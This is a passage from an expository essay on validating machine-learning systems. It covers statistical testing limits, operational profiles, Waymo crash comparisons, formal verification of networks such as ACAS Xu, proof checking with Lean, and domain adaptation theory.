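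The 3/p rule assumes that the tests are independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second records 30,000 of them in under 17 minutes, and most show nearly the same scene as the one before. A team that counted each picture as a test would greatly overstate its evidence. The rule also assumes that the oracle notices every failure and that the developers leave the system unchanged, because retraining it produces a different system with a different p.

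Above all, the testers must draw their cases from the conditions of real use, in the right proportions. Suppose a detector passes 30,000 tests in dry weather, but 5 per cent of its use will be in rain. The tests support an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ on its failure probability in dry weather. But the detector might always fail in rain, so its overall failure probability could be about 5 per cent, or 500 times that limit. To claim 10⁻⁴ for all use, the team must get the untested share of use below 10⁻⁴, unless it has other evidence about the untested conditions. The calculation does not apply when an attacker chooses the inputs, because no distribution fixed in advance describes that choice.

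### Operational profiles

John Musa (1993), an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, explained how to find the right proportions in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering*. An operational profile is a numerical description of how people will use a system. To build one, a developer starts with the types of customer and works down through types of user, system modes and functions to the individual operations the software performs, estimating a probability at each stage. For example, if 20 per cent of the calls through a telephone exchange come from businesses and a tenth of those are conference calls, business conference calls should make up 2 per cent of the tests. Musa wanted developers to spend most of their testing time on the operations that people use most.

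An operating domain states which conditions are in scope, while a profile adds how often each one occurs. Two cities can share a domain that includes rain but have different profiles if it rains on one day in ten in the first and one day in two in the second. A detector that makes more errors in rain will then have a higher error rate in the second city, even though both cities are within its domain.

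Testing according to a profile is established practice for conventional software, and industry standards support it. Dong and colleagues describe it as still at an early stage for machine learning, and they knew of only two recent studies that explicitly took the profile into account. Both proposed ways to choose test cases that let a developer estimate accuracy in use with less effort. Most methods that consider the distribution of inputs are instead designed to find as many misclassified inputs as possible. Developers need such methods to improve a model, but the number of failures found by a deliberate search does not measure how often users will encounter one.

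Random draws from a profile are an inefficient way to test rare dangers. If a condition makes up one in 10,000 uses, a run of 30,000 random tests will include it about three times. Testers can instead run 3,000 tests of that condition and multiply its failure rate by 0.0001 when they calculate the overall rate. The cat and dog testers needed this same correction, and it depends on the profile's weights just as much as random testing does. If the condition actually makes up one in 1,000 uses, it contributes ten times as many failures as the testers calculated.

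### The limits of 1993

In civil aviation, the usual limit for a failure that could destroy an aircraft is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate such a rate for software. Testing one copy would take 342,000 years, and testing 1,000 copies at the same time would still take 342 years.

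They also considered using several programs instead of one. If separate teams write three programs and the aircraft follows the majority, each program can fail more often than the whole system is allowed to, provided that the programs fail independently. If each has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But separate teams may make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so engineers cannot assume independence. Measuring how often the programs fail together would take about as long as testing a single program used alone.

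Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. If an assessor starts with no opinion and sees a system run for t hours without failure, they should give it roughly an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. A thousand hours of testing without failure therefore supports a prediction of about another thousand hours, far short of a million.

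An assessor can make the stronger prediction after the same test only by starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable. Suppose the assessor tests the system for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running another million hours without failure. In the simplest version of the calculation, this requires prior evidence equivalent to 999,000 failure-free hours, so almost all the confidence comes from before the test.

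A program may meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ even if testing cannot prove that it does, so neither result implies that the software is dangerous. Testing is often feasible for less strict limits.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Traffic in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

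The rate of 1.09 is an average over all the country's roads, from motorways to farm tracks. A fleet could drive its 275 million miles on dry suburban streets and still not show that it matched human drivers, because the human rate on those streets may differ from the average.

### What driverless fleets have logged

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths and uses the national fatality rate. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes in the areas where it operates. It has enough for less severe crashes, because they are more common.

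Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The company applies the same methods to the longer record on its website. The rates below are for crashes in which anyone was injured, inside or outside the Waymo car.

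| Area | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Across all five areas, Waymo's rate is 82 per cent lower than the human benchmark, and 95 per cent lower for crashes that cause a serious injury or death.

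The human rates vary even more than Waymo's. Drivers in San Francisco have more than three times the rate of drivers in Phoenix, so the choice of benchmark can change the result considerably. Waymo's rate in Los Angeles is 65 per cent below that of human drivers there and 87 per cent below that of human drivers in San Francisco.

Waymo's researchers therefore compare its cars with human drivers in the same counties, using crash and mileage records for passenger vehicles only and leaving out freeways. They also raise the human injury figures, because people don't report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Crash rates also vary within a county and are generally higher in dense districts, so the researchers divide the map into small cells and weight the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. The two testers could have corrected their scores in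 the same way, by weighting the rate for each animal instead of each map cell.

The researchers still cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages, and crash rates are generally higher late at night. None of the cities has appreciable snow, so neither the human nor the Waymo data cover driving in it. Within these limits the comparison is strong evidence, because Waymo counted crashes during actual use and did not have to guess which conditions its customers would meet. It is not direct evidence about a city with hard winters. For expansion to new areas, Waymo relies on its safety case and its process for approving software releases, and it argues that the crash record adds confidence in that process. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns the company's methods and does not provide a crash rate for snow.

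*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 68 per cent lower over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

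The institute's researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, or 22 per cent of the 736 crashes they examined from all companies. Waymo's figure of 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco covers different events and a longer period, so it does not contradict the institute's 35 per cent. Anyone who quotes either figure has to state what counts as a crash as well as where the cars drove. The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

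A comparison of injuries also depends on who is in the car. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint on crash reports from all US operators, Jang (2026) found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28 per cent of those involving driverless vehicles and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless vehicles with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore explain about 42 per cent of the difference, although the calculation includes only 167 driverless crashes. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated are also 82 per cent less frequent than for human drivers. Empty cars are thus unlikely to account for most of the reduction in crashes, but they make injuries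 a less even basis for comparison.

An overall rate can also hide conditions in which a system does badly. Jang cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, who compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated group was less likely to crash in most of the situations they matched, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. The group included cars with driver assistance, so the result does not apply directly to driverless taxis. A buyer whose vehicles mostly run at dawn would still want the dawn and dusk figure reported separately.

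### What prior evidence can save

Before a car goes on the road, its developers have analysed the design, run simulations and perhaps driven earlier versions for years. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles does not account for any of this evidence. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) make this objection in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* and show how an assessor can include such evidence without becoming too optimistic.

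In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 90 per cent confident that the car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

For driving without a fatal crash, the calculation is short. Let p be the limit to demonstrate, a the lower rate in which the assessor believes, and θ the assessor's confidence in it. The least favourable distribution puts probability θ on the rate a and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car meets the limit are

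θ / (1 − θ) · e^((p − a)n)

Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. If θ is 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1 and the driving evidence has to multiply them by only 2.1. With Kalra and Paddock's limit for p and a tenth of it for a, this takes about 76 million miles, a little over a quarter of the original number, which was calculated without prior evidence. If θ is 0.5, it takes about 300 million miles, more than the original number. Prior evidence therefore reduces the testing substantially only for an assessor who already has good grounds for confidence.

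The formula uses a single rate for the test miles and for future use, so it needs the same assumption about the profile as the 3/p rule. If 5 per cent of future miles will be in snow and none of the test miles were, the odds apply only to the other 95 per cent. The assessor's initial confidence must also be about the intended conditions. A simulation of city streets in summer may justify 90 per cent confidence about those streets, but the assessor would need a separate argument to extend that confidence to mountain roads.

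Dong and colleagues, including Zhao, acknowledge that the earlier work did not explain where to obtain the prior knowledge. For classifiers, they propose calculating it from the operational profile and from robustness tests, which measure how often a small change to an input produces a wrong answer. The method divides the input space into small cells, estimates the probability of error in each and weights each estimate by how often inputs from that cell will occur in use. An assessor therefore needs the profile before the road tests begin, and any mistake in the profile affects both the initial belief and the conclusion drawn from the tests.

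## What formal proof can and cannot cover

A formal proof about a network covers every input in a set, however often each one occurs, so it does not need an operational profile. It does need the set. Most such proofs have this form:

for every x in X: φ(x, f(x)) holds

Here f is the network, X is a set of inputs and φ is a property that links an input to the network's output. In Salay and Czarnecki's notation, X contains the inputs that meet the precondition, and φ is the postcondition. Anyone who wants the proof has to supply both X and φ.

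A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. Suppose a tiny network has one input x and the output max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Let X be the interval from −1 to 1, and let φ require an output of at most 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier can at first show only that the output is at most 2, which does not settle whether φ holds. It then splits X at 0. The second term is 0 on the right half and the first is 0 on the left half, so the output never exceeds 1 and φ holds throughout X. If X runs from −2 to 2 instead, the same network violates φ, and the verifier can return x = 2 as a counterexample.

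Each unit of the form max(0, ·) can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 of them may have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all of them. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, delays splitting units into cases as long as possible and often rules out many cases at once.

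### Assumptions beside the model

In *Trustworthy AI*, the computer scientist Jeannette Wing (2020) proposes writing the assumptions about data into the statement of the proof. Traditional verification shows that M ⊨ P, meaning that a program M satisfies a property P. When a program interacts with its surroundings, engineers often add a description of that environment, E:

E, M ⊨ P

For a self-driving car, E would include traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings. For a learned model, Wing adds the data, D:

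D, M ⊨ P

D includes both the training and test data and the data the model will receive later. Wing does not want a proof for every possible data distribution, because a model needs to work only for those that arise in the real world. Someone therefore has to specify those distributions.

The property P also depends on the task. Wing's example is a model that recognises cars. A dent in a car's side should not change the model's output on the road, but it should on a factory's quality-control line.

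Wing sees a risk of circular reasoning. People have to make assumptions to specify unseen data, and these may be the same ones they made when they built the model. She suggests checking the specification of D by a separate method, such as the statistical tests used to criticise models. Another option is to start with a specification simple enough to check by reading it, and to refine it as verification exposes problems.

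*Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2022) lists modelling the environment as one of the main obstacles to verifying AI systems. A car shares the road with people whose number and behaviour its designers cannot know in advance, so a proof about the car depends on what the designers assumed about those people.

### Aircraft on a collision course

ACAS Xu is a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its designers stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. The software selects a network based on the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. The network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It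 then scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

All five inputs are physical quantities with known ranges. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) uses the ranges from training. The distance is at most 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres), the aircraft's own speed is between 100 and 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder's speed is at most 1,200 feet per second. The angles can take any value. X is therefore a set of encounters between aircraft, and an aviation engineer can tell whether a given encounter is in it.

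Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, four of which appear below.

| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time |
| Similar to the above | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network; counterexamples in 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
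| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample in the one network tested |

The 35 counterexamples to the second property turned out to be acceptable because the requirement had been too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may still advise a turn when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to the fourth property was a real disagreement with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. In both cases the verifier finds the conflict between φ and the network, but people have to decide which is wrong.

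Each of these properties concerns a single run of a network. Whether two aircraft collide also depends on how the aircraft responds to the advice and what the networks advise in the following seconds. Bak and Tran therefore worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, ran the networks at the grid points and looked for a path back to a state in which the aircraft were still out of range. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed the advice instantly and that the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Even so, they found near-collisions, which also occurred when they ran the networks without rounding.

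The favourable assumptions make this result stronger, because a real system must also cope with harder intruders than those that fly straight. The same assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, which would not cover an intruder that turns. Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe under tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. Narrowing the operating domain therefore made a proof possible where the wider domain had included collisions. The networks were an early prototype, and these results do not apply to later versions of ACAS Xu.

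### Small balls around known images

For a camera, nobody can define X as the set of all images that show a pedestrian, because nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian in pixels. Researchers usually start from a known image and let X be a small "ball" of images around it. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every x′ that satisfies

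‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

This means no single input value differs by more than δ between x and x′. For photographs, δ is often a few shades of brightness per pixel.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value may rise or fall by up to two shades, the ball around the image contains up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, images. A proof covers all of them, which no amount of testing could do. But they all look the same to a person, and a photograph of the same street taken a second later would normally lie outside the ball.

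The proof also shows only that the label stays the same. If the network classifies the original image of a pedestrian as a road sign, local robustness means it gives the same wrong label to every image in the ball.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report measurements of this kind in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the latest results of an annual contest between verifiers. One network correctly classified 83.5 per cent of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For 66.0 per cent of the images, a verifier proved that the label stayed correct under any change of up to two shades per pixel value. For another 6.6 per cent, it reached no answer within 1,000 seconds. A network trained to withstand changes of eight shades classified 57.2 per cent of the images correctly, and the verifier proved 35.5 per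 cent robust to changes of that size.

The 66.0 per cent figure combines a proof with an estimate. For each image in that share, the result holds throughout the ball, but the share is an average over CIFAR-10 and may differ for other photographs.

Some researchers give X a physical meaning instead. In one set of 100 problems in the 2026 contest, X contains the changes in an image when an indoor camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools settled 99 of them, but real cameras move much further. In another set, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A learned image generator supplies the controller's images, so the inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Several tools solved all 60 problems, but the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. Someone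 still has to find out whether a real camera on a taxiway would produce similar ones.

Katz and colleagues also define global robustness, which can be checked without starting from a known image. The verifier compares two copies of the network and checks that any two inputs within δ of each other produce scores within ε of each other. In 2017 they could prove this only for small networks. Even a complete proof would not show that the network classifies images correctly, because a network that gives every image the same scores is globally robust.

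### How large a network can be

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 contest, which had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for VGG16, but some of these allowed only one pixel to change.

Far smaller networks can be harder to verify. The winning tool proved 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Each property allowed a change of one shade per value. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the organisers counted ten of its answers to other problems as incorrect. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set of problems, notes that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. Whether a network can be verified therefore depends on the size of X and the kinds of calculation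 inside the network, as well as the number of parameters.

Formal verification of ACAS Xu has progressed rapidly. In 2017, Reluplex needed about 110 hours of computing to prove the first property in the table for 41 networks. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each.

Large language models are hard to verify formally, partly because they have billions of parameters. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers should not try to prove such a model correct in the abstract, because its tasks are too open-ended to specify. They recommend verifying the parts of a system for which people can state a precise property, such as the rules for passing information from the model to a planner.

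A proof also depends on the program that produced it. In the contest's main track, eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Ladner and colleagues want future contests to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### When an attacker chooses the input

An average error rate gives no protection when someone chooses the inputs. Even if a system fails on only one in a billion inputs in ordinary use, an attacker who finds a failing input can submit it every time. If the attacker can choose any input in a set A, the relevant quantity is no longer the average of the error indicator L(x) but its maximum:

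max L(x) over all x in A

A single input in A that the network gets wrong makes this maximum 1, however rare that input would be in ordinary use. Attackers who have a copy of the network don't have to search for such an input at random, because they can calculate how each pixel affects the output and change the image accordingly.

The 2026 contest included three networks that read traffic signs, with accuracies between 81.5 and 96.5 per cent on German signs. The researchers who set the problems chose three test images for each network and drew five balls of different sizes around each image, which gave 45 problems. The winning tool found an image that the network misclassified in 36 of the balls, and no tool proved that any of the other nine contained no such image. Nine test images are too few to estimate how common these weaknesses are, but high accuracy did not rule them out.

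To claim that a system resists attack, engineers must show that it answers correctly for every member of A, which requires stating what the attacker can change. Wing mentions researchers who put graffiti on a stop sign so that a classifier no longer recognised it. Graffiti changes some pixels a great deal, while the usual ball allows every pixel to change only slightly, so a proof of local robustness does not cover graffiti. Engineers could define A as all stop signs with paint on up to a tenth of their surface, but they would then have to describe every image that such a sign could produce.

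### Limits that hold for any input

Some properties hold whatever the input is. Suppose a network calculates a steering angle f(x), and a short piece of ordinary code passes on

g(x) = min(max(f(x), −L), L)

The result always lies between −L and L. The proof takes one line and requires no knowledge of the network, the weather or the training data. But the programmer has to handle the value "not a number", which some software produces after an invalid calculation. It can pass through comparisons with these limits unnoticed.

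This is a counterexample to the claim that every validation needs an operating domain, because X is everything that can reach the software. However, meeting the limit does not make the steering useful, because a network that always returns 0 also meets it and would never turn the car. Proofs with a meaningful X have the same gap. An ACAS Xu network that advised "strong right" in every situation would satisfy the requirement never to report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead.

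Engineers also need to know the conditions of use to choose the steering limit L. A steering angle that is safe at 20 km/h may overturn a vehicle at 120 km/h. The software can guarantee that the angle stays within L for every input, but L is safe only for certain speeds, vehicles and road surfaces. Limits on the actions of language-model agents, such as a maximum payment, also depend on the conditions of use.

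Zheng and colleagues describe a more elaborate wrapper called a Simplex architecture. A learned controller drives the system until a monitor detects danger, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over. This lets engineers use the learned controller without proving it safe. But they verify the simpler controller against a model of the vehicle, and they set the monitor's thresholds partly from tests. Zheng and colleagues state that such thresholds are not formal guarantees.

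### Checking the answer instead of the model

In mathematics, users can check each of a model's answers separately. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step. If a language model writes a proof and the kernel accepts it, the user can rely on the theorem without knowing how the developers trained the model or how often it fails. A model that finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts can still be valuable, because Lean rejects the other 999.

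A user who checks a model's proof with Lean has validated that one answer, but still doesn't know how often the model will succeed on future problems. A model that never produces a valid proof would be useless, even though it would never mislead anyone who checks its work with Lean.

The user must also make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different there. A mistranslation can also produce conditions that nothing satisfies, such as that a number be both greater than 5 and less than 3. Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion about such numbers, just as a verifier can prove any φ when X is empty.

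Yin (2026) makes this point in *Grading the Graders*, a single-author preprint that compares 17 proposals for checking or organising the work of language models. Yin considers the most rigorous to be a scheme that uses Lean to check each step of a model's reasoning. But in that scheme a language model also writes the formal statements, and Lean's kernel cannot check whether they match the original problem. In one of Yin's own experiments, a checker that had passed all 42 of its test cases received the wrong subproblems from the model whose work it was checking. The preprint is weak evidence about how often this happens, but the limitation follows from how a proof assistant works.

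Yin also distinguishes a correct answer from a complete one. Substituting x = 3 into x² = 9 confirms that 3 is a solution but does not reveal that −3 is another. Showing that an answer is complete requires a proof that no other solutions exist. Such a proof is possible for this equation because algebra defines what counts as a solution. A doctor who asks a model for every possible cause of a patient's symptoms has no comparable definition to check the list against.

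Usually nothing can check each of a pedestrian detector's answers in time. A person could look at every image and correct the detector, but the car would then be relying on the person.

### A world model in place of a domain

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different way to state what a proof covers. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as an upper limit on the chance of a serious accident.

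Such a proof need not begin with a list of roads, weather conditions and speeds, because the world model could in principle predict what would happen in unlisted situations, much as the laws of motion predict the path of an aircraft that nobody has flown. This would suit systems with many uses better than defining a separate domain for each use. A world model written in terms of objects and causes is also easier to inspect than a neural network. Engineers can use the same world model to verify several systems.

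The main objection is that somebody has to validate the world model too. Zheng and colleagues, who also want explicit world models, warn engineers not to treat them as unquestionable truth. Errors from sensors and perception carry over into the model, and the links between what a camera records and concepts such as "pedestrian" are often incomplete in an open environment. Bak and Tran's equations of flight are a small world model. They describe the aircraft's motion precisely but don't include an intruder that changes course, so a proof based on them would not cover that case.

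Engineers can build uncertainty into the model, for example by allowing the intruder to turn at any rate up to 3 degrees per second. The proof then covers many more encounters, but it is harder to find and may fail because the system is unsafe in some of them. The limit of 3 degrees per second is still an assumption about which aircraft the system will meet. Engineers could compare it with flight records, but those records might not include a new operator's drones, which may turn faster.

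## What more training data changes and what it leaves open

If flight records leave out a new operator's drones, the obvious remedy is to collect more records. Taken far enough, this remedy seems to make an operating domain unnecessary, because a model with enough data would eventually have seen everything that matters. But "more data" can mean four different things. Take a company whose pedestrian detector learned from 100,000 photographs of Munich streets on dry days. The company could

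- train the detector on a million more photographs of dry Munich streets,
- test it on a million more photographs of those streets,
- record what the cameras see once customers are using the detector, or
- train it on photographs of new kinds, such as snow, night or other cities.

### More photographs of the same streets

A larger training set of the same kind usually gives a better fit. It also makes the detector's score on that set a better guide to its true error rate. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a simple guarantee of this sort. Let R̂(h) be the error rate of model h on n examples and R(h) its true error rate. Before seeing the examples, the developer gives each possible model a weight w(h), and the weights add up to 1. Then, with probability 1 − δ,

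R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln 1/w(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

Suppose the company chooses among 1,000 candidate detectors with equal weights and wants 95 per cent confidence, so δ is 0.05. The true error rate is then at most 2.2 percentage points above the measured one with 10,000 photographs, and at most 0.22 points above it with a million. A neural network has far more than 1,000 possible settings, which makes the bound looser, but it still tightens with n in the same way.

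The guarantee assumes that the n examples and the inputs in use come from the same distribution. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) calls this unrealistic for many applications and gives the example of a spam filter trained on one mailbox and used on another. The Munich company could learn a great deal about its detector's error rate on dry Munich streets from a million photographs taken there, but it could not use them to put any limit on the error rate in snow.

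A million more test photographs would narrow the margin of error around the measured miss rate, since that margin halves each time the number of photographs quadruples. They would also include enough wheelchair users for the company to report a separate miss rate for that group. But they would not reduce the share of use that is untested.

The training and test photographs do not determine the right answer. If the labellers mark people on posters as pedestrians, a million more photographs labelled the same way will teach the detector to brake for posters, and the test will count this as correct.

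### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to prove that data alone can never support a prediction about new cases. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether the other two are tasty.

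Each of the two remaining kinds may be tasty or not, which gives four possible cases. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds in one case, about only one kind in two cases, and about neither in the last. If all four cases are equally likely, every learner is right half the time on average, the same as a coin toss. Tasting the seventh kind doesn't help predict the eighth, which is still as likely to be tasty as not.

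This conclusion depends on treating every possible set of answers as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find no good reason to do so and point out that it amounts to assuming learning is impossible. Goldblum and colleagues add that real data are very different from a random draw from all possible data. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits or more, so at most one random string in 6 × 10²⁹ can be shortened by 100 bits, whereas real datasets can be shortened by far more. Goldblum and colleagues also turned tables of figures, on subjects such as airline delays, into images, and found that networks designed for photographs still fitted the correct labels better than random labels.

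The theorem therefore does not show that a detector will fail on new photographs or that every task needs its own algorithm. It also does not address what happens when a system is moved to a new place. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between a task that a learner cannot learn and a learned model that fails on inputs unlike its training data. Validation in a new city concerns the second problem.

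Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept the weaker claim that any procedure for making predictions from data must have an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. A network that prefers simple patterns may generalize sensibly from dry streets to damp ones. However, that preference comes from how the network is designed and trained, so a safety case needs a reason to think it suits the conditions of use.

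### From one place to another

Research on "domain adaptation" deals directly with a change of place. "Domain" here means a probability distribution rather than a stated set of operating conditions. A model learns from examples of one distribution, the source, and then works on another, the target. Ben-David gives a bound that holds for every model in the class from which the learner chooses:

target error ≤ source error + A + λ

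Two models in the class can disagree at different rates on the source and the target. A is the largest difference between these rates over all pairs of models in the class. λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single model in the class can achieve.

Suppose the Munich detector has an error rate of 2 per cent in Munich, and that for a move to Oslo, A is 10 percentage points and λ is 3. Its error rate in Oslo is then at most 15 per cent. More photographs of Munich can reduce the 2 per cent, but A and λ stay the same because they describe how Oslo differs from Munich. The company can estimate A from unlabelled photographs of Oslo, but λ also depends on the correct labels there. It cannot estimate either until someone has decided to use the detector in Oslo.

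Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked what a learner needs to assume if it has labelled examples from the source but only unlabelled ones from the target. They considered three assumptions:

1. The inputs in the two places are similar.
2. Some model in the class does well in both places.
3. The same input has the same right answer in both places. Researchers call this covariate shift.

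They proved that the learner can fail if either of the first two assumptions is missing, even when the other two hold. Suppose all the labelled photographs show streets by day and all the unlabelled ones show them by night. Two detectors may agree on every daytime photograph but disagree on many night ones. Both detectors fit the labels equally well, so the learner cannot tell which to choose, even though one would do well in both conditions.

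A common remedy is to give more weight to source examples that resemble the target. But Ben-David and colleagues constructed pairs of tasks that a learner cannot distinguish, in which this reweighting greatly improves the result for one task and makes it much worse for the other.

These theorems describe the worst case, and they do not cover a learner that has labelled examples from the target. They also do not imply that a learned system usually performs badly in a new place. Hasan and colleagues' detector did almost as well in Los Angeles as in the European cities it was trained on, but given these theorems, nobody could have known this from the European photographs alone.

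Ben-David also describes a case in which more source data does help elsewhere. Suppose that every input has the same right answer in both places, and that every input found in the target is at least C times as common in the source. Then

target error ≤ source error / C

For example, if night scenes make up 5 per cent of the training photographs and 50 per cent of use, C is 0.1. An error rate of 2 per cent at the source guarantees at most 20 per cent at the target. If more training data cuts the source error to 0.2 per cent, the guarantee improves to 2 per cent. But if use includes snow and the training photographs contain none, C is 0 and there is no guarantee, however low the source error is. The guarantee is also of little use when some errors are unavoidable, such as when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to label correctly.

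Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, without further assumptions, the number of examples needed for domain adaptation can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In the version that Ben-David summarises, it grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs, so greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels would require about 10⁹⁴⁴ examples to reach 95 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence. Real images are much easier than this worst case, because two nearly identical photographs usually have the same right answer.

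Sometimes nobody can collect examples from the target domain. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) discusses a learned model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Scientists adjust the model to recent measurements of the glacier's speed, validate it against changes over the past decade and then use it to forecast the glacier's mass in 2100. The paper recommends that developers specify the conditions for each stage and state how they differ. More measurements from this decade will improve the model, but its users still have to argue that what it learned will hold in a warmer climate.

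### Logs and the long tail

Once customers are using a detector, its logs record the mix of situations they actually encounter, including some that nobody thought of. Safety standards rely on this field data. Abrecht and colleagues point out that ISO 21448, a standard for the safety of road vehicles' intended functions, requires manufacturers to keep monitoring their systems in the field. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a similar requirement in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products.

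A log does not contain the right answers. If the detector misses a pedestrian who steps back before being hit, the entry looks the same as one for an empty street until a person checks the image. A log also covers only the places and conditions in which the company has already allowed the system to run.

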